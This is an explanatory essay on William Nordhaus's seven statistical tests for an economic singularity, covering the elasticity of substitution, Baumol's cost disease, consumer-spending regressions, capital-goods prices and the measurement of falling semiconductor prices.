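# Prices and income shares as tests for an approaching economic singularity

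## What an economic singularity would be and why substitution decides it

An economic singularity is a sharp, lasting acceleration of economic growth. The word comes from writing about artificial intelligence, where it means the moment when machines surpass people at every intellectual task, including designing better machines. The mathematician Irving Good described such a moment in 1965 as an "intelligence explosion". Economists ask the narrower question of whether the output of the whole economy, valued at market prices, would start to grow far faster than before. The American economist William Nordhaus (1941–2026) dated the singularity to the point where output growth passes 20% a year. An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles in 35 years, while one that grows by 20% doubles in just under four.

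Nordhaus taught at Yale from 1967 and shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for bringing climate change into the analysis of long-run growth, as his Business Standard obituary recounts. In a working paper, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed seven tests that anyone can run on ordinary economic statistics. He took no side for or against the singularity, but wanted a "running scoreboard" that would show whether an economy was on a path of stagnation, steady growth or acceleration. Nordhaus (2021) is a revised version with the same title, published in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*. Its introduction, reprinted in the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), states that the singularity is not near but that the tests can give "early warning signs" of it.

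The case for a singularity usually starts from the price of computing. By Nordhaus's estimate, the cost of a standard computation, after inflation, fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2012. That decline alone implies nothing about economic growth, because people need goods such as food as well as information, and production also needs labour, energy and materials. The effect of cheaper computing on growth depends on how easily information can replace these other goods and inputs, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution.

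### Substitution in an everyday case

Suppose a commuter spends $100 a month on taxis, at $10 a ride, and $100 on buses, at $2 a ride. The relative price of a taxi ride is five bus rides. The expenditure share of taxis, which is their share of the travel budget in current money, is one half. If the taxi fare falls to $5, the commuter will take more taxis, but the expenditure share of taxis could rise or fall, because each ride costs less.

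The elasticity of substitution (σ) is the percentage change in the ratio of taxi rides to bus rides when their relative price changes by 1%. If σ is 2 and the taxi fare halves, the commuter takes four times as many taxi rides for each bus ride, and the taxi share of the budget rises from 50% to 67%. If σ is 0.5, the ratio of rides rises by only about two fifths, and the taxi share falls to 41%. If σ is exactly 1, the extra rides offset the lower fare, and the share stays at 50%.

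These modest shifts become extreme if the fare keeps halving. After ten halvings, taxis are about a thousand times cheaper. The commuter with an elasticity of 2 then spends 99.9% of the budget on them, while the commuter with an elasticity of 0.5 spends 3%, despite riding in them more than ever.

A taxi firm uses two inputs, cars and drivers. The drivers' part of its income is the labour share, and the car owner's part is the capital share. As long as every car needs a driver, the firm cannot run more cars for each hour of driving, however cheap cars become, so cheaper cars reduce the capital share. If cars can drive themselves, the firm can replace drivers with cars, and falling car prices can then raise the capital share.

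In his central claim, Nordhaus applies this to the whole economy. If information substitutes easily for other goods or inputs (σ above one), spending moves towards the part of the economy that improves fastest, and overall growth rises. If it substitutes poorly (σ below one), spending moves away from information as it gets cheaper. Computing keeps improving, but its share of the economy becomes too small for further improvement to matter much.

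### What consumers buy

On the demand side, Nordhaus imagines consumers who buy two goods, information and handicrafts. Producers make both from the same general input, which one can think of as labour. Productivity grows at a rate h1 in information and at a slower rate h2 in handicrafts. Competition passes the gains on to buyers, so the price of information falls relative to the price of handicrafts at the rate h1 − h2. By the definition of the elasticity, buyers respond by raising the ratio of information to handicrafts at the rate σ(h1 − h2). Spending is price times quantity, so the ratio of the two expenditure shares changes at the rate

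σ(h1 − h2) − (h1 − h2) = (σ − 1)(h1 − h2).

The formula depends on the assumption that people keep dividing their budget in the same way as they grow richer, as long as prices don't change. Without that assumption, a good's share could rise merely because richer people want more of it.

In an example from Nordhaus, σ is 1.25 and productivity grows 10% a year in information but not at all in handicrafts. The ratio of information's share to handicrafts' share then rises each year by 0.25 × 10%, or 2.5% of its value. Computers had about 2.0% of spending in 2000 and their relative price fell by about 10% a year, so the same calculation gives them a share of about 2.6% ten years later. Nordhaus notes that the actual share rose by almost exactly that much. One product over one decade is weak evidence, though, since people may have bought more computers for reasons other than price.

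If σ is 0.75, the same formula implies that the ratio of the shares falls by 2.5% a year instead of rising. After a century of uninterrupted 10% annual progress, computers would take up about 0.17% of spending.

Total consumption grows at the average of the two productivity growth rates, weighted by expenditure share. In the example with σ at 1.25, the contribution of computers to growth rises over the decade from 0.20% a year (a 2.0% share times 10% productivity growth) to 0.26%. That gain of 0.06 percentage points is too small to notice in national statistics. At this pace, computers would take about 156 years to reach half of all spending.

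The pessimistic version of this mechanism is Baumol's cost disease, named after William Baumol, who argued that services with little productivity growth absorb a growing share of total spending and lower average growth. Nordhaus calls the reverse case "cost euphoria". It has a ceiling, because average growth cannot exceed the higher of the two growth rates being averaged. If information improves by 10% a year, growth in total consumption can approach only 10%, which is below Nordhaus's threshold of 20%. Nordhaus (2017), in a revised draft with the same title, therefore reserved the word "singularity" for the supply side and renamed the demand effect "growth euphoria".

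### What producers use

The supply side has no such ceiling, because information capital is both an input and a product. Computers help to make the output that pays for more computers. Nordhaus's model writes output, Y, as

Y = F(AK, L).

K is the stock of information capital and A its quality, so AK is the effective amount of computing at work. L is labour. Nordhaus also sweeps every other conventional input into L, so it stands for everything that grows slowly or not at all. Doubling both AK and L doubles output. Quality A grows at a constant rate h and L at a constant rate n. The economy saves a fixed fraction s of its output and invests it, while a fraction δ of the capital wears out each year. Two equations follow:

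growth of K = sY/K − δ

growth of Y = α(h + growth of K) + (1 − α)n

Here α is the percentage by which output rises when effective capital rises by 1%. In competitive markets it equals capital's share of income, which is what makes that share worth watching. Subtracting the growth of K from both sides of the second equation gives the growth of output per unit of capital:

growth of Y/K = αh − (1 − α)(growth of K − n)

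The term αh speeds up growth because better capital yields more output. The other term slows growth because returns diminish when capital grows faster than the labour it works with. Which term prevails depends on how α changes over time.

A production function with a constant elasticity of substitution gives the answer:

Y = [b(AK)^ρ + (1 − b)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The constant b, between zero and one, sets the weight of capital. Under competition each unit of an input earns what an additional unit would add to output. Capital's income is therefore b(AK)^ρ × Y^(1 − ρ) and labour's is (1 − b)L^ρ × Y^(1 − ρ). Dividing one by the other removes Y:

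capital's share / labour's share = [b/(1 − b)] × (AK/L)^ρ

So the ratio of the shares grows at (σ − 1)/σ times the growth rate of AK/L. The demand formula has σ − 1 instead of (σ − 1)/σ because it is written in terms of prices rather than quantities. The two formulas agree because a 1% rise in effective capital per worker lowers the relative price of effective capital by 1/σ per cent.

When σ is exactly one (the Cobb-Douglas case), the exponent ρ is zero and α stays constant. Capital growth then rises until it matches output growth, at n + αh/(1 − α). With h at 10%, growth settles about half a percentage point above the growth of labour if information capital earns 5% of income, and five points above if it earns a third. Cheap computing permanently raises growth in this case, but does not make it accelerate.

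With σ below one, α shrinks towards zero as effective capital accumulates. Capital growth therefore adds less and less to output growth, and output ends up growing at n, the same rate as labour. Output per worker stops rising even though computers continue to improve by 10% a year.

With σ above one, α climbs towards one and the brake fades instead. Output becomes proportional to effective capital, so that Y/K grows at the rate h without end. But the growth of capital is sY/K − δ, and if Y/K keeps rising, so does the growth of capital, and with it the growth of output:

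growth of Y → h − δ + sY/K, where Y/K itself grows at h

At an h of 10%, the last part of this sum doubles every seven years. The growth rate is finite on any given date, so output never becomes infinite. "Without limit" means that the growth rate eventually passes any given figure.

The elasticity also determines how slowly capital's share of income rises. At an elasticity of 1.25, (σ − 1)/σ is only 0.2. For capital's share to go from a fifth of income to four fifths, the ratio of capital's share to labor's has to rise sixteenfold. That requires effective capital per worker to rise by a factor of 16 to the fifth power, about a million.

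Nordhaus found the result surprising enough to check it with a simulation. He held labour constant, let the quality of capital improve by 10% a year and again set σ at 1.25. Growth passes 200% a year, the top of his chart's scale, after about 70 years. Other values change the timing, and the 2017 draft adds that slower growth of effective capital greatly delays the acceleration. The blog post *Failed Singularity Model* highlights that growth accelerates although the rate of innovation never changes. The model includes no intelligence explosion, and steady progress in one input is enough if that input can gradually replace the others.

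Labour's share of income tends to zero, yet wage growth reaches 200% a year in year 80. In the production function above, the wage rises with output per worker raised to the power 1/σ. With σ at 1.25, wages therefore grow rapidly along with output per worker, but only four fifths as fast. This result assumes that all labour is alike. If computers replace unskilled workers perfectly, Nordhaus notes, the unskilled wage falls along with the price of capital.

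### How much rests on one number

The role of the elasticity of substitution is easy to miss. In 1965 the economist and computer pioneer Herbert Simon expected that computers would be able to do anything a person can do, yet he forecast only a continuing rise in productivity, "not greatly accelerated". He assumed that capital's share of income would stay nearly constant, so almost all the gains would go to labour. Nordhaus calls this assumption a mistake. Machines that can do everything a worker does are close substitutes for that worker, and with close substitutes capital's share does not stay constant.

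An elasticity above one is a strong condition because it means the economy could produce something with information capital alone. In the constant-elasticity formula, setting L to zero leaves a positive output if σ exceeds one and no output otherwise. Nordhaus illustrates the difference with aircraft. Going from two pilots to one doubles the output per pilot, as many inventions have done in other trades, while going from one pilot to none makes it infinite. A singularity would require going from one worker to none across nearly all work, and Nordhaus gives nursing the sick and reading bedtime stories to children as cases to consider.

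We can't tell from the algebra whether that will happen. The studies that Nordhaus reviews estimate the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.7 to about 1.25, a range that spans the critical value. Those estimates also describe the past. Nordhaus sees no reason why the elasticity should stay constant, and a technology that takes on new tasks would probably change it. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe a race in which machines take over old tasks while innovation creates new ones at which people are better. In their account, labour can keep its place indefinitely. Nordhaus answers that superintelligent machines would automate the work of automation and so outpace the creation of new tasks, but he concedes that this is highly speculative.

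Physical limits raise another doubt. If every product needs some minimum of energy or metal, those inputs cap output however much computing there is. Nordhaus replies that the minimum can shrink, noting that the energy needed for a computation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. But computing is the industry where progress has been fastest, so we can infer little from it about how far the energy needed to smelt steel or heat a house could fall.

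Growth can also become explosive without substitution. In some growth models knowledge is a product like any other, and research has increasing returns, meaning that doubling the resources that go into invention more than doubles the flow of new knowledge. Growth then tends to infinity. Nordhaus set these models aside because productivity growth had not accelerated and because he found it unattractive to assume that research never runs into diminishing returns. In the simplest of these models, people produce output with labour and knowledge alone, so there is no capital share to rise. An acceleration of that kind would show up in productivity and wages, but his tests based on shares could miss it.

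### The seven tests

The 2015 paper derives seven tests from the two models, one of demand and six of supply. The table shows which result on each test would point towards a singularity and how exposed the test is to errors in price statistics. Such errors matter because statisticians find it hard to adjust prices for rapid improvements in quality.

| Test | What to measure | Reading that points to a singularity | Exposure to errors in price statistics |
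|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending | Expenditure shares of goods, compared with changes in their relative prices | Goods whose prices fall fastest gain share | Moderate: prices show which goods got cheaper |
| Productivity growth | Output per hour, or multifactor productivity (output growth that measured labour and capital do not explain) | Growth rate rises | High |
| Capital's share of income | National income that does not go to labour | Rises, in the end towards 100% | Low: current money only |
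| Prices of capital goods | Price of capital relative to output or wages | Falls ever faster, until all capital gets cheaper as quickly as information capital | Moderate: some errors cancel |
| Capital-output ratio | Quality-adjusted capital divided by real output | Rises very rapidly | Moderate: some errors cancel |
| Weight of information capital | Its share in the value of the capital stock | Rises, in the end towards 100% | Low: current money only |
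| Wage growth | Hourly pay relative to the price of output | Rises, in the end to extreme rates | High |

Faster productivity growth is the most important of these predictions but the least specific, since many things besides computers could cause it. Nordhaus regards capital's share of income as a clearer sign. He calls tests based on shares "substitution tests". When an item's price falls, its share in current prices can rise only if its quantity rises faster than its price falls, which is what an elasticity above one means.

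Under the constant-elasticity formula, output becomes proportional to effective capital as capital's share of income approaches one, so the capital-output ratio levels off. If capital starts with 30% of income and σ is 1.25, the ratio first rises about 400-fold. A rapid rise is therefore the sign to look for on the way to a singularity, but a ratio that has stopped rising would not by itself rule one out.

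Nordhaus changed the list of tests as he revised the paper. The 2017 draft keeps the demand test but no longer counts it as a test for a singularity. It also replaces the tests based on capital-goods prices and wage growth with two new ones. One is a direct test of whether the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour exceeds one. This tests for the cause of a singularity, whereas the others test for its effects.

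The other new test is for progress that is missing from the statistics. If statisticians understate how much airlines' computers have improved, they will also understate the airlines' inputs, and the missing improvement will show up as unexplained productivity growth in air travel. Hidden progress in computing should therefore appear as faster productivity growth in industries outside information technology, at least those whose output is easy to measure.

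The archive behind the 2021 article, *Data and Code for: Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), contains files for the demand regression, the growth model, capital stocks, and productivity by industry. The industry figures are used in the test of hidden progress. The growth-model file is dated June 2014 in its name, which suggests that Nordhaus used much the same model in the working paper and the published article.

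## Consumer spending on goods that get cheaper

The demand-side test compares the change in each consumer good's relative price with the change in its share of spending. Demand is elastic (σ above one) if the goods that got cheaper fastest gained share, and inelastic if they lost it.

### Baumol's cost disease and its reverse

Baumol's argument starts from wages. Suppose that car workers produce 2% more each year, while barbers give the same number of haircuts an hour. Barbers would leave for the car factory if their pay fell behind, so wages rise by 2% a year in both trades. The price of a car stays the same because car workers' output rises as fast as their pay. The price of a haircut doubles in 35 years because barbers earn more for the same number of haircuts.

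Suppose also that people start out spending equal amounts on cars and haircuts. If they keep buying the same number of haircuts for each car (σ of zero), haircuts take up two thirds of this spending after 35 years, which is the cost disease. At a σ of 1, the share of haircuts stays at one half. At a σ of 2, it falls to one third, which is cost euphoria.

Baumol believed the cost disease had already set in. In 1985 he, Sue Anne Batey Blackman and Edward Wolff argued that the quantities of stagnant and progressive output had stayed roughly in proportion since the war. Because the relative prices of stagnant services had risen, their share of spending had grown dramatically. Nordhaus objects that they measured quantities at the prices of a fixed base year. When relative prices change a lot, output shares calculated this way depend on the year chosen.

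*Baumol's Diseases* (Nordhaus 2006; journal version 2008) checked these claims against US industry data for 1948–2001. Stagnant industries did have rising relative prices, but their output fell relative to other industries instead of keeping pace. Their share of total output in current money still tended to grow, though this relationship was only marginally significant. An elasticity between zero and one would produce this combination, because people would buy relatively less of what becomes more expensive but wouldn't cut back enough to spend less on it.

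### Ninety categories of spending since 1929

For the singularity paper, Nordhaus turned from what industries produce to what consumers buy. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, has data on consumer spending and prices going back to 1929. They now cover about 90 categories, from owner-occupied housing to food that farm households grow for themselves. He ran a simple regression across the categories for several periods:

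change in ln(share) = β0 + β1 × change in ln(price of the good / price of all consumption) + error

Written in terms of prices, the earlier share formula implies that the slope β1 is roughly 1 − σ, so a positive slope means inelastic demand. The relation is approximate because a single slope covers many goods with different elasticities.

| Period | Slope | t-statistic | Observations | Implied σ |
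|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929–1948 | 0.25 | 1.10 | 48 | 0.75 |
| 1948–1969 | 0.90 | 2.59 | 54 | 0.10 |
| 1969–1990 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 83 | 0.94 |
| 1990–2013 | −0.17 | −1.58 | 90 | 1.17 |
| 1929–2012 | 0.44 | 2.04 | 48 | 0.56 |
| Subperiods pooled | 0.19 | 2.10 | 246 | 0.81 |

The t-statistic is the slope divided by its standard error. A value above about 2 or below about -2 is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

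Nordhaus gives most weight to the pooled and full-period results, and concludes that demand is inelastic. The pooled slope of 0.19 implies a σ of about 0.81, with a 95% margin of error from about 0.63 to 0.99. The latest period's slope of −0.17 implies a σ of about 1.17, which would make demand elastic, but the margin of error runs from about 0.96 to 1.38 and so includes values below one.

Recent figures should arguably count for more in a test meant to warn of future change. The implied elasticity has risen in each period since 1948, from 0.10 to 0.94 to 1.17. Some of this rise may come from the changing list of goods. The result for 1929–2012 uses only the 48 categories with data going back to 1929, so it leaves out home computers and internet access, which are central to a singularity test.

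In the 2017 draft, Nordhaus notes that a single good with rapidly falling prices would be enough to speed up growth if it took over the whole budget. This could happen even if demand for most goods were inelastic, so an average across goods could hide it.

### Six information-technology categories

Nordhaus therefore looked separately at six information-technology categories. The figures are yearly averages for 1990–2012, according to the 2017 draft. The changes in share are growth rates, so a rise from 1.00% to 1.05% of spending is a 5% change. The last column applies the regression's formula to each category on its own.

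| Category | Change in relative price | Change in expenditure share | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications | −2.9% | −1.3% | 0.6 |
| Video equipment | −11.1% | −1.8% | 0.8 |
| Information equipment | −21.1% | +4.7% | 1.2 |
| Internet | −5.4% | +24.7% | 5.6 |
| Telephone (probable label) | −6.3% | +3.3% | 1.5 |
| Photographic equipment | −3.2% | −6.1% | −0.9 |

The fifth label is a guess, because the original table has two rows named "Telecommunications" while the accompanying text lists telephones.

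As a group, these categories became steadily cheaper and gained share in every subperiod, as cost euphoria would require. But within the group, larger price declines did not consistently go with larger gains in share. Information equipment had the steepest price decline and gained share, while video equipment had the next steepest and lost share. The internet gained share more than five times as fast as information equipment, with about a quarter of the price decline. A straight line through the six points has a slope of about −0.06, which would put σ just above one. Leaving out the internet changes the slope to −0.38.

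Price can't be the main reason for the two most extreme results. Few households had internet access in 1990, so its share would have soared even at a constant price, as it would for any successful new product. Photographic equipment has a negative elasticity, which means that people bought less of it relative to other goods even as it got cheaper.

Consumers kept taking pictures, but with their phones. Nordhaus estimates that the camera in an iPhone 6 cost about $20 and compares its quality to that of a separate camera priced at $100 to $200. Spending on photography had moved into another category, so cameras' share of spending fell in the statistics.

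Telephone equipment, telecommunication services and internet access together still made up only 2.3% of US consumer spending in 2015, according to Nordhaus. Consumers bought only 23% of the information technology sold in the United States in 2002, and businesses bought the rest. When cheaper computing lowers an airline's fares, the test counts what consumers spend on those flights as transport. These figures also predate consumer spending on AI services, which a later section covers.

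### The size of the drag on growth

Even if demand is inelastic, the effect on growth may be too small to matter. Nordhaus calculated this effect for twelve categories with reliable prices and large differences in growth, including food, housing, electricity, new cars, gasoline, information equipment and tobacco. He multiplied the change in each category's share by the change in its price and added up the results. The shift in spending lowered consumption growth by 0.098% a year, or by 0.015% without gasoline.

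Gasoline dominates the measured drag because it has a large share of spending and drivers hardly reduce their purchases in the short run when its price rises. The calculation multiplies the change in price by the change in share, and for gasoline the two rise and fall together, so the product is positive either way. A price swing that ends where it began therefore adds to the measured drag twice, even though spending has not shifted permanently. Oil prices also have little to do with progress in making gasoline, so the smaller figure is the better guide to the effect of technology.

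Nordhaus concludes that changing shares are a force for stagnation, but an extremely weak one. The figure of 0.015% is hard to distinguish from zero, so it is better evidence that the effect is weak than that it favors stagnation.

### Other reasons for a share to change

The regression measures the elasticity of substitution only if nothing else links prices to spending. In the 2017 draft, Nordhaus therefore assumes that technology drives prices, does not respond to demand, and is unrelated to shifts in demand.

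Buyers and sellers determine prices and quantities together. A craze for a product can raise both its price and its share of spending, which looks like inelastic demand. Demand can also look more elastic than it is. A growing market for computers pays for the research and factories that make computers cheaper, so a rising share may be a cause of the falling price. We don't know which error is larger across the 90 categories.

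The estimated slope could also be wrong if prices are mismeasured. According to the review *Revisiting Baumol's Disease*, some economists argue that productivity in services grows faster than official figures show. If they are right, service prices have risen less than the data suggest. The shares in current money would be unaffected, but the same shifts in share would correspond to smaller price changes.

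Rising incomes pose a bigger problem, since richer people spend a smaller part of their budget on food and a larger part on services such as health care. Nordhaus assumes that these income effects are unrelated to price changes. If the goods that richer people want also become more expensive, the regression's estimate of the price effect will include the effect of income.

A model with both effects makes the danger clear. Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2022), in *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*, write the change in relative spending on two kinds of services as

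change in ln(spending ratio) = (1 − σ) × change in ln(price ratio) + (ε1 − ε2) × change in ln(real consumption)

Here ε1 and ε2 describe how strongly demand for each kind responds to income. Suppose that σ is 1.25, the relative price of health care rises by 1% a year, real consumption grows by 2% a year and ε1 exceeds ε2 by 0.2. The price effect reduces the ratio of health care spending to spending on other services by 0.25% a year, while the income effect raises it by 0.40%, so the ratio grows by 0.15% a year. An economist who attributed this growth to prices alone would infer a σ of 0.85 and diagnose cost disease, although health care and other services are good substitutes.

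### Estimates that allow for rising incomes

Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, estimated a model of this kind for agriculture, manufacturing and services, using US household surveys from 1999–2010 and data on 39 countries since the Second World War. Income effects account for more than 73% of the shift in employment between sectors that their model predicts within countries. They contrast this with earlier work by the economist Timo Boppart, who found roughly equal roles for income and prices.

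Part of their case rests on comparing quantities with spending. If σ is below one and only prices matter, a sector that becomes relatively more expensive should sell relatively less but take in relatively more money, so output and spending should move in opposite directions. Nordhaus found this kind of pattern among US industries. Across the broad sectors, however, output and spending move together, which requires some other factor, such as income, that moves both in the same direction.

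Because prices respond to demand, Comin and colleagues also replaced the prices each household faces with a measure built from prices in other regions of the United States, which a local surge in demand should not affect. A nationwide surge could still distort the result unless the regression controls for it, as some of theirs do. They treat a σ below one between broad sectors as the realistic case, so allowing for income does not by itself overturn Baumol's diagnosis.

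Duernecker and colleagues divided services, which make up about four fifths of the US economy, into progressive industries, whose productivity grows faster than the average for services, and stagnant ones, whose productivity grows more slowly. They find that progressive and stagnant services are good substitutes for each other, with a σ above one, even though goods and services as a whole are poor substitutes, with a σ below one.

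Their argument is based on a change around 1970. Until then, stagnant services became more expensive relative to progressive services, and relative spending on them rose. After 1970, their relative price rose faster, but relative spending on them levelled off. If the two kinds of services were poor substitutes, relative spending should have risen faster too. The pattern would make sense if people want more stagnant services as they get richer, but switch to progressive ones as stagnant services become relatively more expensive. In the model, these two effects roughly cancelled out after 1970.

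Household surveys support this account, though income affects spending on the two kinds of services only slightly differently. Duernecker and colleagues estimate, controlling for region and date, that households with 1% more income spend about 1.12% more on stagnant services, 1.07% more on progressive services, and less than 0.8% more on goods. Richer households therefore favour stagnant services, whose relative prices rise, which contradicts the assumption behind Nordhaus's regression. Because the regression ignores income, it probably understates how readily people substitute between these services.

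Baumol's disease did, however, slow US productivity growth in the past. Duernecker and colleagues calculated how fast multifactor productivity would have grown between 1949 and 2019 if 63 industries had kept their early postwar shares of output. Growth would have averaged 0.81% a year instead of 0.57%, and productivity would have been 18% higher by 2019. This drag of 0.24 percentage points is much larger than the one in Nordhaus's twelve categories. The calculation covers the whole economy and includes the accumulated shift in industry shares since the early 1950s, including the move from goods to services. The drag peaked at 0.48 points in 1979–1989 and had shrunk to 0.13 points by 2009–2019.

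They expect the effect of the cost disease to remain smaller than in the past. Goods are now only about a fifth of the economy, so little is left to shift into services. Substitution within services also limits the disease. In their model, stagnant services can come to dominate only if their productivity growth exceeds a threshold. Below it, their relative price rises so fast, and incomes grow so slowly, that people switch to progressive services instead. Overall productivity growth then approaches the rate in progressive services. That would be a mild form of cost euphoria, subject to the same ceiling on growth, so shifts in demand alone could not produce a singularity.

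The result may not hold in other countries. Duernecker and Sanchez-Martinez (2021) expect the drag from structural change to fade quickly in the United States but not in Europe, where some service industries with stagnant productivity have expanded strongly.

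## The falling price of computers and other capital goods

Businesses buy most information technology, and a singularity would have to come from what they produce with it. Two of the seven tests therefore measure capital goods, one by their price relative to wages and the other by their quantity relative to output (the real capital-output ratio).

### What should speed up near a singularity

In Nordhaus's model, information capital improves at a constant rate, so the price of a given amount of computing also falls at a constant rate (10% a year in his simulation), however close the singularity is. Only the price of capital as a whole can fall at an accelerating rate, because it is an average over everything from servers to warehouses.

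Suppose that computers get cheaper relative to output at a rate h of 10% a year, while the relative price of all other capital stays the same. If computers make up a share θ of the value of the capital stock, capital as a whole gets cheaper by θ × h a year. That is 0.5% when computers are 5% of the stock, 5% when they are half of it, and close to 10% when they are nearly all of it.

Whether θ rises depends on how easily computers can replace other kinds of capital. With σ as the elasticity of substitution between the two, the share formula for consumer goods applies here as well, so the ratio θ/(1 − θ) changes at the rate (σ − 1)h. The rate at which capital as a whole gets cheaper then changes each year by

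(σ − 1) × h² × θ(1 − θ).

Every term after σ − 1 is positive, so the price decline speeds up if σ is above one and slows down if it is below one. The change is small at first. If computers start at 5% of the stock and σ is 1.25, the decline goes from 0.5% to 1.0% a year over 30 years, and computers take about 118 years to reach half of the stock. If σ is 0.75, the decline slows to 0.24% a year over the same period. After ten years the two paths are about a quarter of a percentage point apart, a gap that ordinary swings in building costs could easily hide.

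### A falling price also fits stagnation

The price of computers falls by 10% a year on both paths because it does not depend on σ. It also does not depend on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which determines whether the growth model leads to singularity or stagnation. Even decades of steeply falling computer prices are therefore not evidence for either outcome. The evidence is in how buyers respond to those prices, which shows up in income shares.

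In the 2017 draft, Nordhaus compares the change in each asset's share of the capital stock with the change in its relative price. The implied elasticity for computers fell from 1.05 in 1989–2000 to 0.60 in 2000–2015, and the one for software fell from 3.64 to 1.25. Both products got cheaper relative to other capital after 2000, but computers lost share while software gained it, a difference that a price index alone would not show.

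Even if the price of capital as a whole clearly began to fall faster, this would not settle whether a singularity is approaching. It would suggest that computers are replacing other equipment, whereas a singularity requires capital to replace workers. An office can replace its typewriters and filing cabinets with computers and still need a clerk at every desk.

Measuring the price of capital against wages takes workers into account, but only indirectly. This relative price falls at the rate at which capital gets cheaper relative to output, plus the rate at which wages rise relative to output. In the model, wages level off when growth stagnates, so the second rate goes to zero, but they accelerate when growth takes off, so capital gets cheaper relative to wages ever faster. Most of the extra information thus comes from wages, which have their own test. Anything else that raises wages, such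 as better schooling, also makes capital look cheaper by this measure.

### The record to 2012

The cost of a standard computation has fallen 53% a year since 1940, but the price test, which covers all private fixed assets (buildings, equipment, software and other intellectual property), shows a much slower decline. According to the 2015 paper, the price of these assets relative to wages fell by 1.4% a year in 1960–1990, 1.5% in 1990–2000 and 0.5% in 2000–2012. The decline slowed after 2000, whereas the theory of an approaching singularity predicts that it should accelerate.

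Computers were too small a part of capital for their falling price to have much effect on the price of capital as a whole. They made up 0.5% of the value of private fixed assets in 2012, while buildings and other structures made up about 78%. Even if computer prices had fallen 53% a year, that would have lowered the overall price of capital by less than 0.3% a year.

Official computer prices also fell much more slowly than the cost of a computation. In the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment, chained price index*, the index for computers and peripheral equipment falls from about 814,000 in 1959 to 102 in 2012 (2017 = 100), or about 16% a year. Part of the gap exists because the index covers whole machines and equipment such as printers, not just processing.

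The table shows these prices beside Nordhaus's figures for the price test and for the capital-output ratio. All figures are average changes per year.

| Period | Official price of computers | Price of all private fixed assets relative to wages | Capital-output ratio: all private fixed assets | Capital-output ratio: computers | Capital-output ratio: software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1990 | −17.2% | −1.4% | −0.5% | no figure | +18.2% |
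| 1990–2000 | −17.7% | −1.5% | −1.2% | +21.1% | +10.2% |
| 2000–2012 | −9.0% | −0.5% | −0.2% | +6.3% | +3.2% |

Rising wages account for all of the decline in the price of capital relative to wages. Nordhaus reports that wages rose relative to the price of output by 1.8%, 2.0% and 1.1% a year in roughly the same three periods. Each rate is higher than the rate at which capital got cheaper relative to wages, so capital became more expensive relative to output, by about half a percentage point a year throughout. His other wage series, for private business, rose faster and implies a larger increase. On the stricter reading of the test, capital should get cheaper relative to output, so the trend was in the wrong direction.

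### Capital relative to output

A footnote in the 2017 draft links the two tests. Let V be the money value of the capital stock, Q the money value of a year's output, and pK and pY the prices of capital and output. The quantity of capital is K = V/pK and the quantity of output is Y = Q/pY. Dividing one by the other gives

K/Y = (V/Q) / (pK/pY),

or in terms of growth rates,

growth of K/Y = growth of V/Q − growth of pK/pY.

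For example, suppose a company with annual sales of $10 million owns computers worth $1 million, and computer prices halve while the company's own prices stay the same. If it still keeps $1 million worth of computers, its real capital-output ratio for computers doubles. If it keeps $1.5 million worth, the ratio triples, and if it keeps $500,000 worth, the ratio does not change. The real ratio therefore depends on both the fall in price and how buyers respond to it, while the price test leaves out the response.

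Nordhaus expects the capital-output ratio to rise ever faster near a singularity, because information capital grows quickly and because it makes up a growing share of all capital. Only the second reason distinguishes a singularity from stagnation. In the growth model, the quality-adjusted ratio is AK/Y, which grows at h minus the growth rate of Y/K. If capital and labour are poor substitutes, Y/K eventually becomes constant and the ratio rises by h, or 10% a year, forever, even though output per worker has stopped growing. If they are good substitutes, Y/K rises, so the ratio grows by less than 10% a year and eventually levels off. A rising ratio of computing power to output is therefore compatible with both stagnation and a singularity.

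A falling ratio is easier to interpret. For all private fixed assets, the ratio declined in each of the three periods, and Nordhaus counts the test as negative. He points out that the ratio for information capital rose, but that this capital was too small to lift the total. The increase was also slowing. Some of the early growth in software reflects a starting point near zero, since software's share of the capital stock in 1960 rounded to 0.0%.

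The identity can show the source of the slowdown for computers. Their official price fell by 9.0% a year in 2000–2012, and faster relative to the price of output, which was rising. But the real stock of computers grew by only 6.3% a year relative to output, so their money value must have shrunk relative to output by roughly 3% a year or more. Businesses took part of the gain from cheaper computers as savings rather than as more computing, as one would expect with an elasticity below one.

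### How statisticians allow for better machines

All of these figures depend on price indexes that count a faster computer as a larger quantity of computing. If a $1,000 machine does twice as much as last year's $1,000 machine, the measured price of computing has halved.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a "matched model" method to track producer prices for microprocessors, the chips that do a computer's main calculations. As *Breaking Moore's Law Does Not Compute* explains, the Bureau follows the list price of each product over time and adds new products to the index as separate items. This works if the maker cuts the price of the old chip when a better one comes out, because the price cut then reflects the new chip's advantage. It fails if the maker keeps the old chip's list price the same until it stops selling it, because the index then shows no change even though buyers get much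 more for their money.

Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, argue that this happened. During the 2000s, Intel, the dominant maker of microprocessors, became much less likely to lower a chip's list price over the chip's life. The three economists instead built a "hedonic" index, which uses a regression to estimate how prices depend on performance and then tracks the price of a fixed level of performance across old and new products.

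Byrne and colleagues' measure of chip prices agreed closely with the official index until 2004, but the two then diverged. For 2008–2013, their measure fell 43% a year, while the official index fell 8%. Over five years, processing power that once cost $100 would cost $6 by their measure and $66 by the official one. The slower decline in the official index was therefore largely due to a change in how Intel set its prices.

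Official computer prices may suffer from a similar problem, but this is less certain. According to Newswise's *New study suggests that rapid innovation in semiconductors provides hope*, the three economists were puzzled that computer prices had not followed chip prices down, and suspected measurement problems in the computer index. Alternatively, chips may be too small a part of a computer's cost for its price to fall as quickly.

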